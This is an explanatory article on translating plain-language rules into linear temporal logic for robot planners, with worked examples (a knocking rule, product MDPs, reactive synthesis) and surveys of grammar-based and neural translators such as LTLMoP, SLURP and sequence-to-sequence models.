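# Teaching agents rules in plain language by translating them into temporal logic

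## What is a temporal-logic rule, and how does an agent plan against it?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time, such as that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one event comes before another. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known member, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for checking computer programs. Roboticists later used it to plan robots' behaviour. A person who wants a robot to deliver a parcel, stay out of the laboratory and knock before entering an office can state all three requirements in LTL, and an algorithm can then compute behaviour that satisfies them. However, most people cannot write LTL. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) names scalability and this lack of expertise as the two main bottlenecks in applying formal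 methods. This lack of expertise has led to interest in translators, which are programs that turn an ordinary sentence into a formula.

A small social rule is enough to show what such a translator has to produce: "Knock before you enter the office." For the robot's first entry, the formula is

(¬enter) W knock

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until", so the robot must not enter until it has knocked. Other readings of the sentence, such as one that requires a knock before every visit, have different formulas. The first formula follows a common pattern, which *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, Specification Patterns' online catalogue of recurring formulas, lists under "precedence". *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, uses the same name in its examples from business processes and defines the pattern as "b can be executed only if a has been executed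 before".

### Propositions, traces and operators

The words *enter* and *knock* in the formula are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. LTL doesn't define what they mean, so whoever builds the robot has to decide what counts as knocking, such as a motor command or a sound picked up by a microphone. That decision goes into a labelling function, which maps each state of the robot's world to the set of atomic propositions true in it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses three kinds of proposition: those true while the robot is in a given region, those true while it performs a given action, such as running a camera, and those true while a sensor detects a given thing.

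As the robot acts, the labelling function turns its history into a trace, which is the sequence of sets of propositions that hold at each moment. Let *deliver* be a third proposition, true when the robot hands over the parcel. If the robot knocks, enters and then hands over the parcel, the trace is { }, {knock}, {enter}, {deliver}. The first set is empty because the robot is still approaching the door at moment 0.

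Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and five temporal operators. Below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

- X φ ("next") is true at a moment if φ is true at the following moment.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at a moment if φ is true then or at some later moment.
- G φ ("always") is true at a moment if φ is true then and at every later moment.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at moment i if there is a moment k, equal to i or later, at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including k.
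- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true at a moment if φ U ψ is true there or G φ is true there.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. Only X and U need separate definitions, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ", G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, and W can be defined from U and G. Many papers write G as a box, F as a diamond and X as a circle.

The clause for U makes (¬enter) U knock true when *knock* holds at some moment k and ¬enter holds at every moment before k. In the polite trace, *knock* holds at moment 1, and *enter* is not in the set for moment 0, the only earlier moment. So (¬enter) U knock is true, and therefore (¬enter) W knock is too. The entry at moment 2 doesn't affect the result, because the clause restricts only the moments before the knock.

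Suppose the robot instead enters without knocking, delivers the parcel, leaves and only then knocks, giving the trace { }, {enter}, {deliver}, { }, {knock}. The only candidate for k is moment 4. The "until" half requires moments 0 to 3 to be free of *enter*, but *enter* occurs at moment 1, so that half fails. The "always" half, G ¬enter, also fails at moment 1. The trace therefore violates the rule, even though the robot eventually knocks.

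A robot that spends the whole day in the corridor, neither knocking nor entering, also obeys the rule, because G ¬enter is true even though no k exists. With U in place of W, the same robot would break the rule, since U requires it to knock eventually even if it never enters. The weak operator is therefore the right one here. The clause places no condition on moment k itself, so a robot that could knock and enter at the same moment would also satisfy the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues' process models exclude such cases by assuming exactly one action at each moment, and the rest of the example makes the same assumption.

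Pnueli had in mind programs that run without end, so standard LTL traces are infinite, but an errand ends. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine what changes when the same formulas apply to finite sequences, a version known as LTLf. X φ is false at the last moment because there is no next one, and G φ covers only the time up to the end. Some formulas change meaning altogether. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever, as in a patrol, but on a finite trace it means only that φ is true at the last moment. Infinite traces can also satisfy some formulas that finite ones cannot. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a formula requiring that *a* occurs, that a *b* follows every *a* and an *a* follows every *b*, and that the two never occur at once. They used a model checker, a program that tests formulas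 automatically, to show that precedence, the pattern behind the knocking rule, keeps its meaning when one extends a finite trace with an endless tail in which nothing happens. The same held for every other standard pattern in their list except one.

### From the formula to an automaton

A finished trace is easy to check by hand, but a robot has to know while it is still acting whether its next step would break a rule. Engineers therefore convert the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one set at a time and keeps track of the rule's status.

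For the knocking rule the conversion follows from a simple equivalence: φ W ψ is true now exactly if ψ is true now, or φ is true now and φ W ψ is true at the next moment. Put in the propositions. Either the robot knocks now, and the rule has no further claim on it. Or it neither knocks nor enters, and at the next moment it faces the same rule as before. Or it enters without a knock, and nothing later can help. These are the three automaton states:

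- **Not yet knocked**, where the automaton starts. A knock moves it to *knocked*, an entry moves it to *violated*, and anything else leaves it where it is.
- **Knocked**. No later event changes this state.
- **Violated**. No later event changes this one either.

On the polite trace, the automaton stays in *not yet knocked* at moment 0, moves to *knocked* at moment 1 and remains there. On the rude trace, it reaches *violated* at moment 1. A finite trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in *not yet knocked* or *knocked*.

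The construction works for any LTLf formula, and *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) still relies on it for its planner. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the general method. It first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for one input. It then converts this into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one, and removes the states from which success is impossible. The current state of the trimmed automaton determines which actions are legal. For example, the robot may do anything except enter in *not yet knocked*, and may also enter once it reaches *knocked*.

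Each of the first two steps can enlarge the automaton exponentially. Combining rules also multiplies the number of states. Ten short rules, each about knocking at a different office, need an automaton that records which doors the robot has knocked on. Even if all the rules share a single *violated* state, that automaton has 2¹⁰ + 1, or 1,025, states.

### Why the robot's location is not enough

Suppose the robot's world has just two locations, the corridor and the office, and the robot is standing in the corridor with the parcel. Its location alone doesn't determine whether it should go in, because it stands in the same corridor before and after it knocks.

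Planners usually look for a policy, which picks an action in each situation. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, call a policy stationary if it depends only on the current state. No stationary policy over the two locations does the errand reliably. If the policy for the corridor is "knock", the robot knocks forever, and if it is "enter", the robot enters without knocking. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the robot enters with probability p at each step and knocks otherwise, it breaks the rule on its first step with probability p, and if p is zero, it never delivers the parcel.

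The automaton state records the missing fact, whether the robot has knocked. So the planner works on pairs, each a location and an automaton state. This is the product construction, and two locations times three automaton states give six product states.

| Product state | If the robot knocks | If it enters | If it leaves the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, not yet knocked | corridor, knocked | office, violated | – |
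| corridor, knocked | no change | office, knocked | – |
| corridor, violated | no change | office, violated | – |
| office, not yet knocked | – | – | corridor, not yet knocked |
| office, knocked | – | – | corridor, knocked |
| office, violated | – | – | corridor, violated |

(A labelling function in the strict sense reads states. Knocking and entering are things the robot does, so here the label belongs to the step. One could store the latest action in the state instead, which comes to the same thing with a larger table.)

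The robot begins in *corridor, not yet knocked*. The delivery has its own formula, F deliver, but since the robot can always hand over the parcel once it is inside, the planner needs only a path to the office that avoids the two violated states. The planner removes those states and searches the rest. In the path it finds, the robot knocks, which leads to *corridor, knocked*, then enters, which leads to *office, knocked*, and hands over the parcel. Entering without knocking is shorter but leads to *office, violated*. The robot cannot reach *office, not yet knocked* from the corridor, so that state matters only for a robot that starts in the office.

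A stationary policy is sufficient on the product, where the agent knocks in one of the corridor states and enters in the other. In the building itself, the same policy needs one bit of memory to tell those two states apart. That bit comes from the formula, so the planner doesn't have to find it.

### Planning when actions can fail

Real actions have uncertain results. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. A policy can therefore produce many different traces. Its satisfaction probability for a formula is the total probability of the traces that satisfy the formula, and planning means finding a policy that maximizes this probability. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and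 colleagues, 2011) sets out the problem in this form for robots.

The product construction also works for MDPs. In *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (2012), when the world moves from state s to state s′, the automaton moves from q to the state that it assigns to the label of s′, and this joint step has the same probability as the MDP's step from s to s′. Planning then no longer requires the formula. It becomes a reachability problem, in which textbook algorithms find a policy with the best chance of reaching a product state whose automaton part is accepting.

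Some invented numbers show how. Let the robot's knock succeed nine times in ten. In eight cases out of a hundred the arm misses the door and nothing changes. In the remaining two, the robot pushes an unlatched door open and rolls into the office without having knocked. Write x for the best probability of delivering the parcel without a violation, starting in *corridor, not yet knocked*. From *corridor, knocked* success is certain, and from any violated state it is impossible, so

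x = 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × x + 0.02 × 0

which gives x = 0.9 / 0.92, about 0.978. The best policy knocks until a knock succeeds and then enters. No policy does better, because every attempt to knock carries the same small risk.

A fixed script of "knock, then enter" would do worse, since it enters even after a miss. Xuan and Wang make the same point with a five-state example. In one part, an action reaches a first target with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to where it was, while another action takes the agent permanently to a second target. To be sure of visiting both targets, the agent must repeat the uncertain action until it works and only then take the other. A policy based only on the current state and time, without the history, cannot guarantee this.

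Xuan and Wang mainly study planners that have both an objective and a constraint. In the parcel example, suppose the building's owner cares more about the knocking rule than about the mail, and asks for the highest chance of delivery subject to at least a 99 per cent chance of no violation. A policy that keeps knocking until it gets in commits a violation with probability 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2 per cent, which is too high. Even a single attempt carries a 2 per cent risk, so a policy without randomness must never try. With probability 0.46, a random policy can keep knocking until it gets in, and otherwise it stays in the corridor. This uses exactly the permitted 1 per cent and delivers the parcel on 45 per cent of days. Xuan and Wang show that such problems can need policies that use both randomness and memory. They give a linear program for computing one when both formulas are "co-safe",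 meaning that whenever a trace satisfies the formula, some finite initial part of it is enough to prove this. They also warn that a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas together may not meet the required threshold on the constraint.

Tasks without an end, such as "keep visiting both wings", need a more complex automaton. Ding and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of sets of states. It accepts an infinite trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) applies the same approach to norms. The planner looks for regions of the product where the agent can stay forever while meeting that condition, and maximises the chance of reaching one.

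### Planning against whatever the environment does

An MDP planner needs probabilities. When these are unknown, or when a likely outcome is not good enough, an agent can instead use reactive synthesis to look for a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues present synthesis as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the sensor propositions, for instance by making a person appear, and then the robot chooses its move. If the robot has a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, the specification is realisable, and the algorithm extracts that strategy as an automaton that runs the robot. If the environment can force a failure, the specification is unrealisable and the algorithm returns no controller.

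For unrestricted LTL, this computation can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues reduce this by using a restricted class of formulas, for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states. Every formula in the class has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the robot does its task". In their running example, a robot searches four regions of a twelve-region map for a character named Nemo, stops and switches on its camera when it sees him, and resumes the search when he disappears. The example assumes only that the robot does not see Nemo at the start and that its sensor reading for him can change only in the four regions where he can be seen. The class excludes some formulas, such as F G φ, which means that from some moment on, φ is always true. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that they seldom needed the excluded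 formulas.

Specifications can be unrealisable for quite different reasons. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give "Go to region 1 and never leave region 4" as a plain contradiction, which no trace at all can satisfy. A task can also require a move between two regions that no path connects. The interesting failures are those in which every rule is sensible and obeying all of them is often possible. Add to the knocking rule a second one, "if someone inside calls for help, go in at once":

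(¬enter) W knock

G (call → enter)

The robot can obey both rules if nobody calls. But the environment may begin with a call, and the robot can take only one action at that moment. It must either enter without knocking, which breaks the first rule, or knock instead of going in at once, which breaks the second. No controller can therefore satisfy both. Relaxing the second rule to G (call → F enter), "go in sooner or later", makes the pair realisable again, but it sets no limit on how long the robot can delay, even though the caller may need help.

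Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran into a clash of this kind when they wrote ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places. One rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. Another required the robot to start herding a dog when it sensed one, unless it was already herding a cat. A third originally required it to start herding a cat when it sensed one, unless it was already herding a mouse. They had not considered that the robot might sense a dog and a cat at the same time, in which case the rules required it to herd both. The algorithm therefore produced no automaton, and they added an exception to the cat rule for when the robot senses a dog. Handwritten code with the same flaw might have run for weeks before the robot sensed both animals at once.

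### What the guarantee covers

When a planner returns a controller, it also provides a proof that the robot's behaviour will satisfy the formula, either in every case or with a stated probability. Engineers value this guarantee highly, and few other ways of programming a robot offer it. However, the proof depends on premises, and if any of them is false, the robot can misbehave even though the mathematics is correct.

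The guarantee depends partly on the model of the world. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that if someone picks the robot up and puts it down in another region, the automaton most likely has no valid transition left, and execution halts. The same happens if Nemo appears in region 9, where the model assumes he cannot be. *Where's Waldo?*, an earlier paper by Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, describes a nursery robot that looks for crying babies and fetches an adult. Its design assumes that a baby does not stop crying on her own. The specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot does its task", which is logically true whenever the assumptions fail, so the guarantee then lapses. The authors point out that the assumptions may fail because the environment is faulty, or because the robot itself kept the environment from reaching its goals.

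The planner's proof also assumes that the labelling function is correct. The 2009 work on reactive planning assumes perfect sensors. Much of the later work on agents that learn by trial and error, such as *PlatoLTL* (2026), still assumes that a labelling function is available. If the function reports a knock whenever the arm touches any hard surface, a robot that taps the wall and rolls in satisfies (¬enter) W knock, and the planner's proof still holds. Some research loosens this assumption. Ding and colleagues let each proposition hold at a location with a known probability, so an item may be missing from a room, or an upload station may be occupied, when the robot arrives. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) handles uncertainty about which labels apply where by attaching label probabilities to the edges of the product. Its planner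 has a weaker goal, which is to find a policy with a non-zero chance of reaching an accepting state at the lowest expected cost.

The planner receives only the formula, not the sentence it was translated from, so its guarantee doesn't cover whether the formula means what the user intended. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it is equivalent to the user's intended formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both, and they note that a well-formed formula can fail this test. For example, a translator might swap the two halves of the rule and produce (¬knock) W enter, which forbids knocking until the robot has entered. This formula is valid LTL and has its own three-state automaton. The planner would find that the robot can satisfy it by going straight through the door, and would certify that plan with probability one.

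## How can a grammar turn a sentence into a formula?

An expert can keep a translator from swapping the two halves of a rule by fixing in advance where each half goes. The expert lists the kinds of sentence a user may write and the formula for each, so the program only has to recognise the sentence and fill in the names. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas took this approach in *Translating structured English to robot controllers* (2008). Structured English is a small set of sentence forms that people can read as ordinary English and a program can parse unambiguously.

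### Structured English

The open-source toolkit LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning) includes a parser for such sentences. *Provably-correct robot control with LTLMoP, OMPL and ROS* (Wong, Finucane and Kress-Gazit, 2013) explains that the toolkit turns a structured English specification into a controller that is guaranteed to complete the task, if the task is feasible. If it isn't, the toolkit shows the user what the problem is.

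The grammar covers goals, safety sentences (rules about what must always or never hold) and conditionals, according to Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (2014). It also accepts descriptions of places that use words such as "between" and "near". Every sentence has to end up in the restricted class of formulas that makes synthesis fast, whose full name is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Both the assumptions about the environment and the requirements on the robot can contain three kinds of part:

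- an initial condition, which describes moment 0 and has no temporal operator;
- a safety condition, G ψ, where ψ mentions only the current moment and the next one;
- a goal, G F ψ, which requires ψ to hold again and again.

An invented specification for the parcel robot shows how the sentence forms map onto these parts.

| Sentence | Part | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The environment starts with no person in view. | environment, initial condition | ¬person |
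| The robot starts in the corridor. | robot, initial condition | corridor |
| Always stay out of the laboratory. | robot, safety | G ¬laboratory |
| If you sense a person, activate the camera. | robot, safety | G (X person → X camera) |
| Visit the office. | robot, goal | G F office |

The parser joins the robot's lines with "and" and puts the environment's line in front of the arrow:

¬person → (corridor ∧ G ¬laboratory ∧ G (X person → X camera) ∧ G F office)

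The camera rule has an X on both sides because the initial conditions already cover moment 0. The rule applies from moment 1 onwards, and at each of those moments the camera must be on if the robot senses a person.

In the last line, "Visit the office" has become a requirement to be in the office infinitely often, because GR(1) has no goal of the plain form F office. The person who wrote the sentence may not expect this. If the specification also contains "Visit the corridor", the robot will go back and forth between the two forever. To ask for a single visit, the writer needs an extra proposition that records whether the visit has happened.

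The knocking rule runs into the same difficulty, since GR(1) has no W operator either. A writer can get around this with a new proposition, *knocked*, that is false at the start, and two safety conditions:

G (X knocked ↔ (knocked ∨ X knock))

G (enter → knocked)

The first makes *knocked* true from the first knock onwards, and the second forbids entering while it is false. If the robot does not knock at moment 0, the two together permit exactly the same behaviour as (¬enter) W knock. The new proposition holds the same bit of information that the three-state automaton stored in its states, but here a person had to think of it. This supports the complaint by Lignos and colleagues that users of structured English still need to understand many details of the logic and the synthesis process.

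### Computing a formula word by word

A grammar can also assign a meaning to each word and compute the meaning of the sentence from the way its words combine. Dzifcak, Scheutz and colleagues built such a parser for an office robot that takes spoken instructions (*What to do and how to do it*, 2009). They observed that an instruction such as "Go to the breakroom" gives both a goal, being in the breakroom at some future moment, and an action, going there. Their parser therefore produces a goal formula and an action script in parallel.

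The goal formula is written in CTL*, a temporal logic that extends LTL with the operators A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"). These let a formula refer to futures that the robot could bring about but does not. Dzifcak and colleagues want them for requirements such as always being able to reach a charging station, even on a trip when the robot never recharges. The script is written in a simplified dynamic logic, which builds programs out of basic actions: "α; β" means "do α, then β", "α ∪ β" means "do one or the other", and "α*" means "repeat α".

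The lexicon gives each word a grammatical category and, for each output, a meaning. The categories come from combinatory categorial grammar, which builds them from a few basic types such as S (a clause), NP (a noun phrase) and N (a noun). A phrase with the category S/NP becomes a clause when a noun phrase follows it. A backslash means the missing piece is on the left, so (S/S)\S, the category of "and", first takes a clause on its left and then one on its right.

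Meanings are functions in the lambda calculus, where λx. at(x) stands for the function that takes x and returns at(x). These are the entries that matter for "go to the breakroom and report the location of the blue box":

| Word | Category | Goal meaning | Script meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to | S/NP | λx. at(x) | λx. go_to(x) |
| the | NP/N | λx. x | λx. x |
| report | (S/PP)/NP | λx λy. report(x, y) | λx λy. report(x, y) |
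| of | PP/NP | λx. x | λx. x |
| and | (S/S)\S | λx λy. F (x ∧ F y) | λx λy. x; y |

PP here is a phrase beginning with "of". The entry λx. x returns its input, so "the" and "of" play a grammatical role but add nothing to the formula. The lexicon also contains a second meaning for "and" that doesn't specify an order, but the derivation below uses the sequential one.

Whenever two neighbouring categories fit together, the parser combines them and applies one word's function to the other's meaning.

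| Words so far | Category | Goal | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| the breakroom | NP | breakroom | breakroom |
| go to the breakroom | S | at(breakroom) | go_to(breakroom) |
| report the location | S/PP | λy. report(location, y) | λy. report(location, y) |
| report the location of the blue box | S | report(location, blue_box) | report(location, blue_box) |
| go to the breakroom and | S/S | λy. F (at(breakroom) ∧ F y) | λy. go_to(breakroom); y |
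| the whole sentence | S | F (at(breakroom) ∧ F report(location, blue_box)) | go_to(breakroom); report(location, blue_box) |

The finished goal requires the robot to be in the breakroom at some moment and to report the location then or later. It contains neither A nor E, so it is also an ordinary LTL formula. The derivation uses the action *report* where the formula strictly needs a proposition such as *reported*, so the parser relies on a separate mapping from actions to propositions.

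A sentence often has several possible derivations because many words have more than one category. The parser uses rules of thumb to choose among them. It first tries categories whose missing pieces occur in the rest of the sentence, and it combines simpler categories before more complex ones.

Because the parser works on words rather than whole sentences, it can handle some variation in phrasing. Dzifcak and colleagues report that an instruction to move to the breakroom and then wait produces the same goal and script even when it mentions the waiting first. They say systems based on sentence templates cannot do this. They also say that having both outputs is useful because the robot can compare a new goal with its existing ones before accepting the instruction, and can use the script as a partial plan for a planner to complete.

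### The office robot

Dzifcak and colleagues installed the parser in DIARC, a robot architecture also used by a later system for teaching norms through dialogue. The robot was a wheeled Pioneer with a camera, a laser scanner and an annotated map of an office corridor and its rooms. Through a wireless microphone, a person told it to go to the breakroom and report the location of the blue box. The robot had the goal formula ready as soon as the person finished speaking. It found no conflict with a higher-priority goal and answered, "OK, going to breakroom". There it found a blue box and said, "The blue box is by the printer."

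The evaluation was qualitative. Dzifcak and colleagues say that the robot also carried out "various other similar instructions", including one to go to Room 7 and wait until a light came on, and succeeded every time. However, they don't give the number of instructions or speakers, and they left a formal study with human subjects for later. The demonstration shows that the method can run in real time on a physical robot, but doesn't measure its accuracy.

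To report where the box is, the robot first has to look for it, but neither the sentence nor the script mentions looking. The researchers therefore built a search into the "report" action. The goal formula doesn't require the box to be in the breakroom, so a robot that notices a blue box in the corridor and reports it after arriving would satisfy it.

One entry in the printed lexicon appears to be wrong. "Before" has the same category as "and", so x stands for the clause on its left and y for the clause on its right. Its script, x; y, follows the expected order, but its goal, F (y ∧ F x), reverses it. If the left clause is "clean Room 1" and the right clause is "go to the breakroom", the script has the robot clean the room and then go to the breakroom. The goal requires it to be in the breakroom and to clean Room 1 then or later, so a robot that ran the script correctly would not have reached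 its goal. The mismatch may be only a slip in the table, since none of the test instructions that Dzifcak and colleagues quote contains "before".

Even with the order corrected, the entry would not produce the knocking rule. F (knock ∧ F enter) requires the robot to knock and to enter at some point, so a robot that never enters violates it. The formula also allows the robot to enter without knocking, as long as it later leaves, knocks and enters again. In the entry, "before" orders two tasks, whereas in "Knock before you enter the office" it puts a condition on entering. A hand-written lexicon can include both meanings, but only if someone notices that both are needed.

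### A general parser with verb frames

In the 2009 system, grammar and meaning share one lexicon, so a robot with a new job needs new grammatical entries as well as new meanings. Lignos and colleagues wanted to avoid this "fragile process of grammar engineering". Their language module, SLURP (Situated Language Understanding Robot Platform), replaces structured English in LTLMoP. It analyses the sentence with general-purpose tools and introduces temporal logic only at the end.

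A tagger first marks each word's part of speech, and a parser then arranges the words in a tree. Commands such as "Go to the hallway" have no stated subject, so another program inserts the implied one, which lets the same rules handle both commands and statements such as "A patient is in r1".

SLURP then looks up the verb in VerbNet, a large database that groups verbs that share a sense, such as "carry", "lug" and "haul". For each sense, VerbNet lists frames, the combinations of roles that can go with the verb. "Carry meals from the kitchen to all patient rooms" fits a frame with an agent (the robot), a theme (meals), a source (the kitchen) and a destination (all patient rooms). It would also fit a frame without a source, but SLURP picks the frame that fills the most roles.

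Finally, small templates, or macros, turn the filled frame into LTL. "Go to the hallway" produces three formulas, where *mem* is true once the robot has been in the hallway:

¬mem

G (X mem ↔ (mem ∨ X hallway))

G F mem

The knocking rule needed the same kind of extra proposition in GR(1), but here the program supplies it. After one visit, *mem* stays true, so the goal stays satisfied. "Patrol the hallway" has no natural end, so it becomes G F hallway directly. The verb determines whether the formula requires one visit or endless visits, whereas someone writing a specification in structured English has to work this out themselves. For "all patient rooms", SLURP repeats the macro for every room labeled "patient".

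Negation needs special treatment because a "not" in the sentence doesn't always become a "not" in front of the whole formula. Lignos and colleagues translate "Don't go to the hallway" directly as the safety condition G ¬hallway, instead of building it from the goal that "Go to the hallway" would produce. In "If you see an intruder, do not activate your camera", the "not" applies only to the second half, so the formula is G (X intruder → X ¬camera).

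### How well the general parser did with new users

Lignos and colleagues tested SLURP in a video game that simulated search and rescue. After four practice scenarios, fourteen participants each directed a robot around a floor of fourteen rooms and had it defuse bombs. The experimenters told them to talk to the robot as they would to a person who needs instructions, and gave them no hints about its vocabulary. All fourteen participants completed the task.

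The participants typed 628 commands. The researchers excluded 69, including jokes, commands with typing errors, requests for things the robot couldn't do in the scenario, and needless repetitions of commands that had already failed. SLURP turned 526 of the remaining 559, or 94.1 per cent, into a working controller. Counting all 69 exclusions as failures would lower the rate to 83.8 per cent, but that is too harsh because some of them weren't commands at all.

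In ten of the 33 failures, the tagger mistook a word such as "rescue" for a noun, because it was trained mostly on news reports, which contain few commands. In nine, SLURP had no robot action for the verb. For example, it had one for "go" but not for "walk". Seven were shorthand commands, mostly just the word "defuse". The remaining seven included pronouns, as in "If there is a bomb, defuse it".

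The researchers used the system's responses to label commands automatically as understood, and did not compare each formula with a reference formula, so the 94.1 per cent doesn't measure how often the formula had the intended meaning. The scenario was also narrow, since participants needed only two kinds of action, moving and defusing, and the researchers had added "defuse" to VerbNet for the study. Still, the study gives better evidence than the office demonstration, because the users were unfamiliar with the system and chose their own words. Specific feedback also helped them recover from most failures. When a pronoun caused the problem, the system replied, "Sorry, I don't understand what you mean by 'it'."

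### Explaining why an instruction is impossible

The parser can accept a set of instructions that are impossible to carry out together. Just reporting the failure does little to help a user who cannot read LTL. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented one of the first systems that let a user find a succinct cause of such a failure by talking to the robot. The 2014 work extends it to instructions that fail only in some environments.

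The explanation depends on the generation tree, a record that SLURP keeps while it translates. The user's sentence is at the root, the LTL formulas are the leaves, and in between are short descriptions of each step, such as "Visit 'lounge'". A program can follow the tree back from a formula that causes a problem to the sentence that produced it.

The system finds the troublesome formulas by looking for a minimal core, a part of the specification that is impossible by itself but becomes possible if any formula is removed from it. Suppose a user gives three instructions: don't go to the kitchen, visit the kitchen, and always activate your camera. The core contains the prohibition, the goal of visiting the kitchen, and the formula that defines how the robot remembers a visit, but not the camera rule. The robot replies that it cannot achieve the goal "Visit 'kitchen'" and quotes the two sentences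 responsible.

Lignos and colleagues describe two ways to compute a core. The first writes out the robot's possible behaviour over a fixed number of steps as a large formula without temporal operators. A standard solver can then show that no behaviour satisfies the formula and return a minimal contradictory part of it. The second is slower but more general. The system removes safety requirements one at a time and checks whether the robot could then reach its goal. If it could, the requirement belongs to the core and the system puts it back. Otherwise, the system discards it.

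The core can include instructions that seem unrelated to the conflict. In a hospital example, a user tells the robot not to activate its camera in restricted areas, to avoid the lounge, to start in the central hall and to keep the camera on at all times. The core includes all four instructions, even "Avoid the lounge". The hall is restricted, but the lounge next to it is not, so without that instruction the robot could move into the lounge as it switched the camera on.

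Some instructions fail only if the environment behaves in a certain way, as with the clash between knocking and answering a call for help. In the hospital example, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" conflict only when the user walks into the kitchen. For such cases, the system offers a game in which the user plays the robot and the program controls the environment. The program puts the person the robot must follow in the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the program blocks the move and displays the instruction that forbids it.

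None of this directly detects a mistranslation. A robot can easily carry out the reversed rule (¬knock) W enter, so there is no core to find. But the generation tree lets the user see how the system parsed the sentence. If someone asks "What are you doing?", the robot answers from the tree, for instance that it is trying to "visit kitchen", and a user who wanted something else may notice.

### What hand-written rules cost

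The main strength of these translators is that a person can inspect them. SLURP's translation is deterministic, so the same sentence gives the same formula every time, and a person can trace a mistake to the entry or macro that caused it. For example, a careful reader can find the problem with the entry for "before" in the printed table without running the robot, and correcting that line would correct the translation of every sentence that uses it.

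This approach limits which sentences can be translated. The 2009 parser requires every word to be in its lexicon and every instruction to be complete and grammatical, but people often speak in incomplete or ungrammatical sentences. SLURP accepts far more wordings but still fails on some everyday ones. Lignos and colleagues note that it handles "activate your camera" but may fail on "turn on your camera", because the tagger often mislabels the word "on".

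Each new domain also needs expert work, though the amount varies. To add "defuse", a developer edits a VerbNet file and links the verb to an existing macro. "Carry" takes much more work, because someone proficient in LTL has to write conditions that let the robot pick things up only at the source and when its hands are empty, and put things down only at the destination and when it is holding something. Lignos and colleagues reply that an expert does this once, whereas users of LTL or structured English face similar work with every specification. Their argument is reasonable for a hospital that wants the same dozen actions every day, but weaker for a household robot whose owner keeps thinking of new rules.

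Newer systems still use this approach. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, cite LTLMoP's structured English as a user-friendly way to write specifications, although they note that advances in large language models have made translation from unrestricted language popular. Schön and colleagues combine the two ideas. In one of their translators, an expert or a published collection of patterns supplies a list of questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and a fixed formula for each pattern. A trained model only answers the questions, so the output is always a well-formed formula. But this translator can express only combinations of the listed patterns, so for more deeply nested rules they built a second one that has no list and chooses the formula's symbols itself.

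## How do trained models and large language models translate commands?

A hand-written grammar covers only the wordings its designers foresaw. A neural network can instead learn from examples how sentences correspond to formulas, much as a machine translation system learns from English texts and their French translations. However, few people can write LTL, so sentences paired with correct formulas are scarce and expensive. Much of the research since 2018 has tried to reduce the number of these examples needed.

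### Learning from sentences paired with formulas

Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2018), treated commands as one language and formulas as another. Their sequence-to-sequence model has two networks. The encoder turns the sentence into lists of numbers. The decoder writes the formula one symbol, or token, at a time, each time picking the most probable token given the sentence and the tokens so far. Training adjusts both networks to make the tokens of the reference formula more probable. For example, "Go through the yellow room to the blue room" should produce F (Y ∧ F B), where Y and B are true in the yellow and blue rooms.

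The researchers collected sentences by showing crowd workers pictures of routes that a robot should and should not take, and asking for a one-sentence instruction. The workers preferred to say what the robot should do rather than what it should avoid. When the intended rule was to reach the green room and avoid the yellow one, they often named the rooms the robot should pass through and never mentioned yellow, so the researchers had to relabel these sentences by hand. The researchers also added data by swapping colours, so a command about the red room produced three more about the blue, green and yellow rooms. The final collection for this domain had 3,382 commands but only 39 different formulas.

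The best version of the model produced the exact reference formula for 95.5 per cent of the commands held back for testing. The researchers then tested whether the model could write formulas that were not in its training data, and concluded that this remained an open problem. The model also made some errors that a planner cannot catch. In a few cases it chose the right type of formula but swapped the rooms, which sent the robot to the room it was supposed to avoid.

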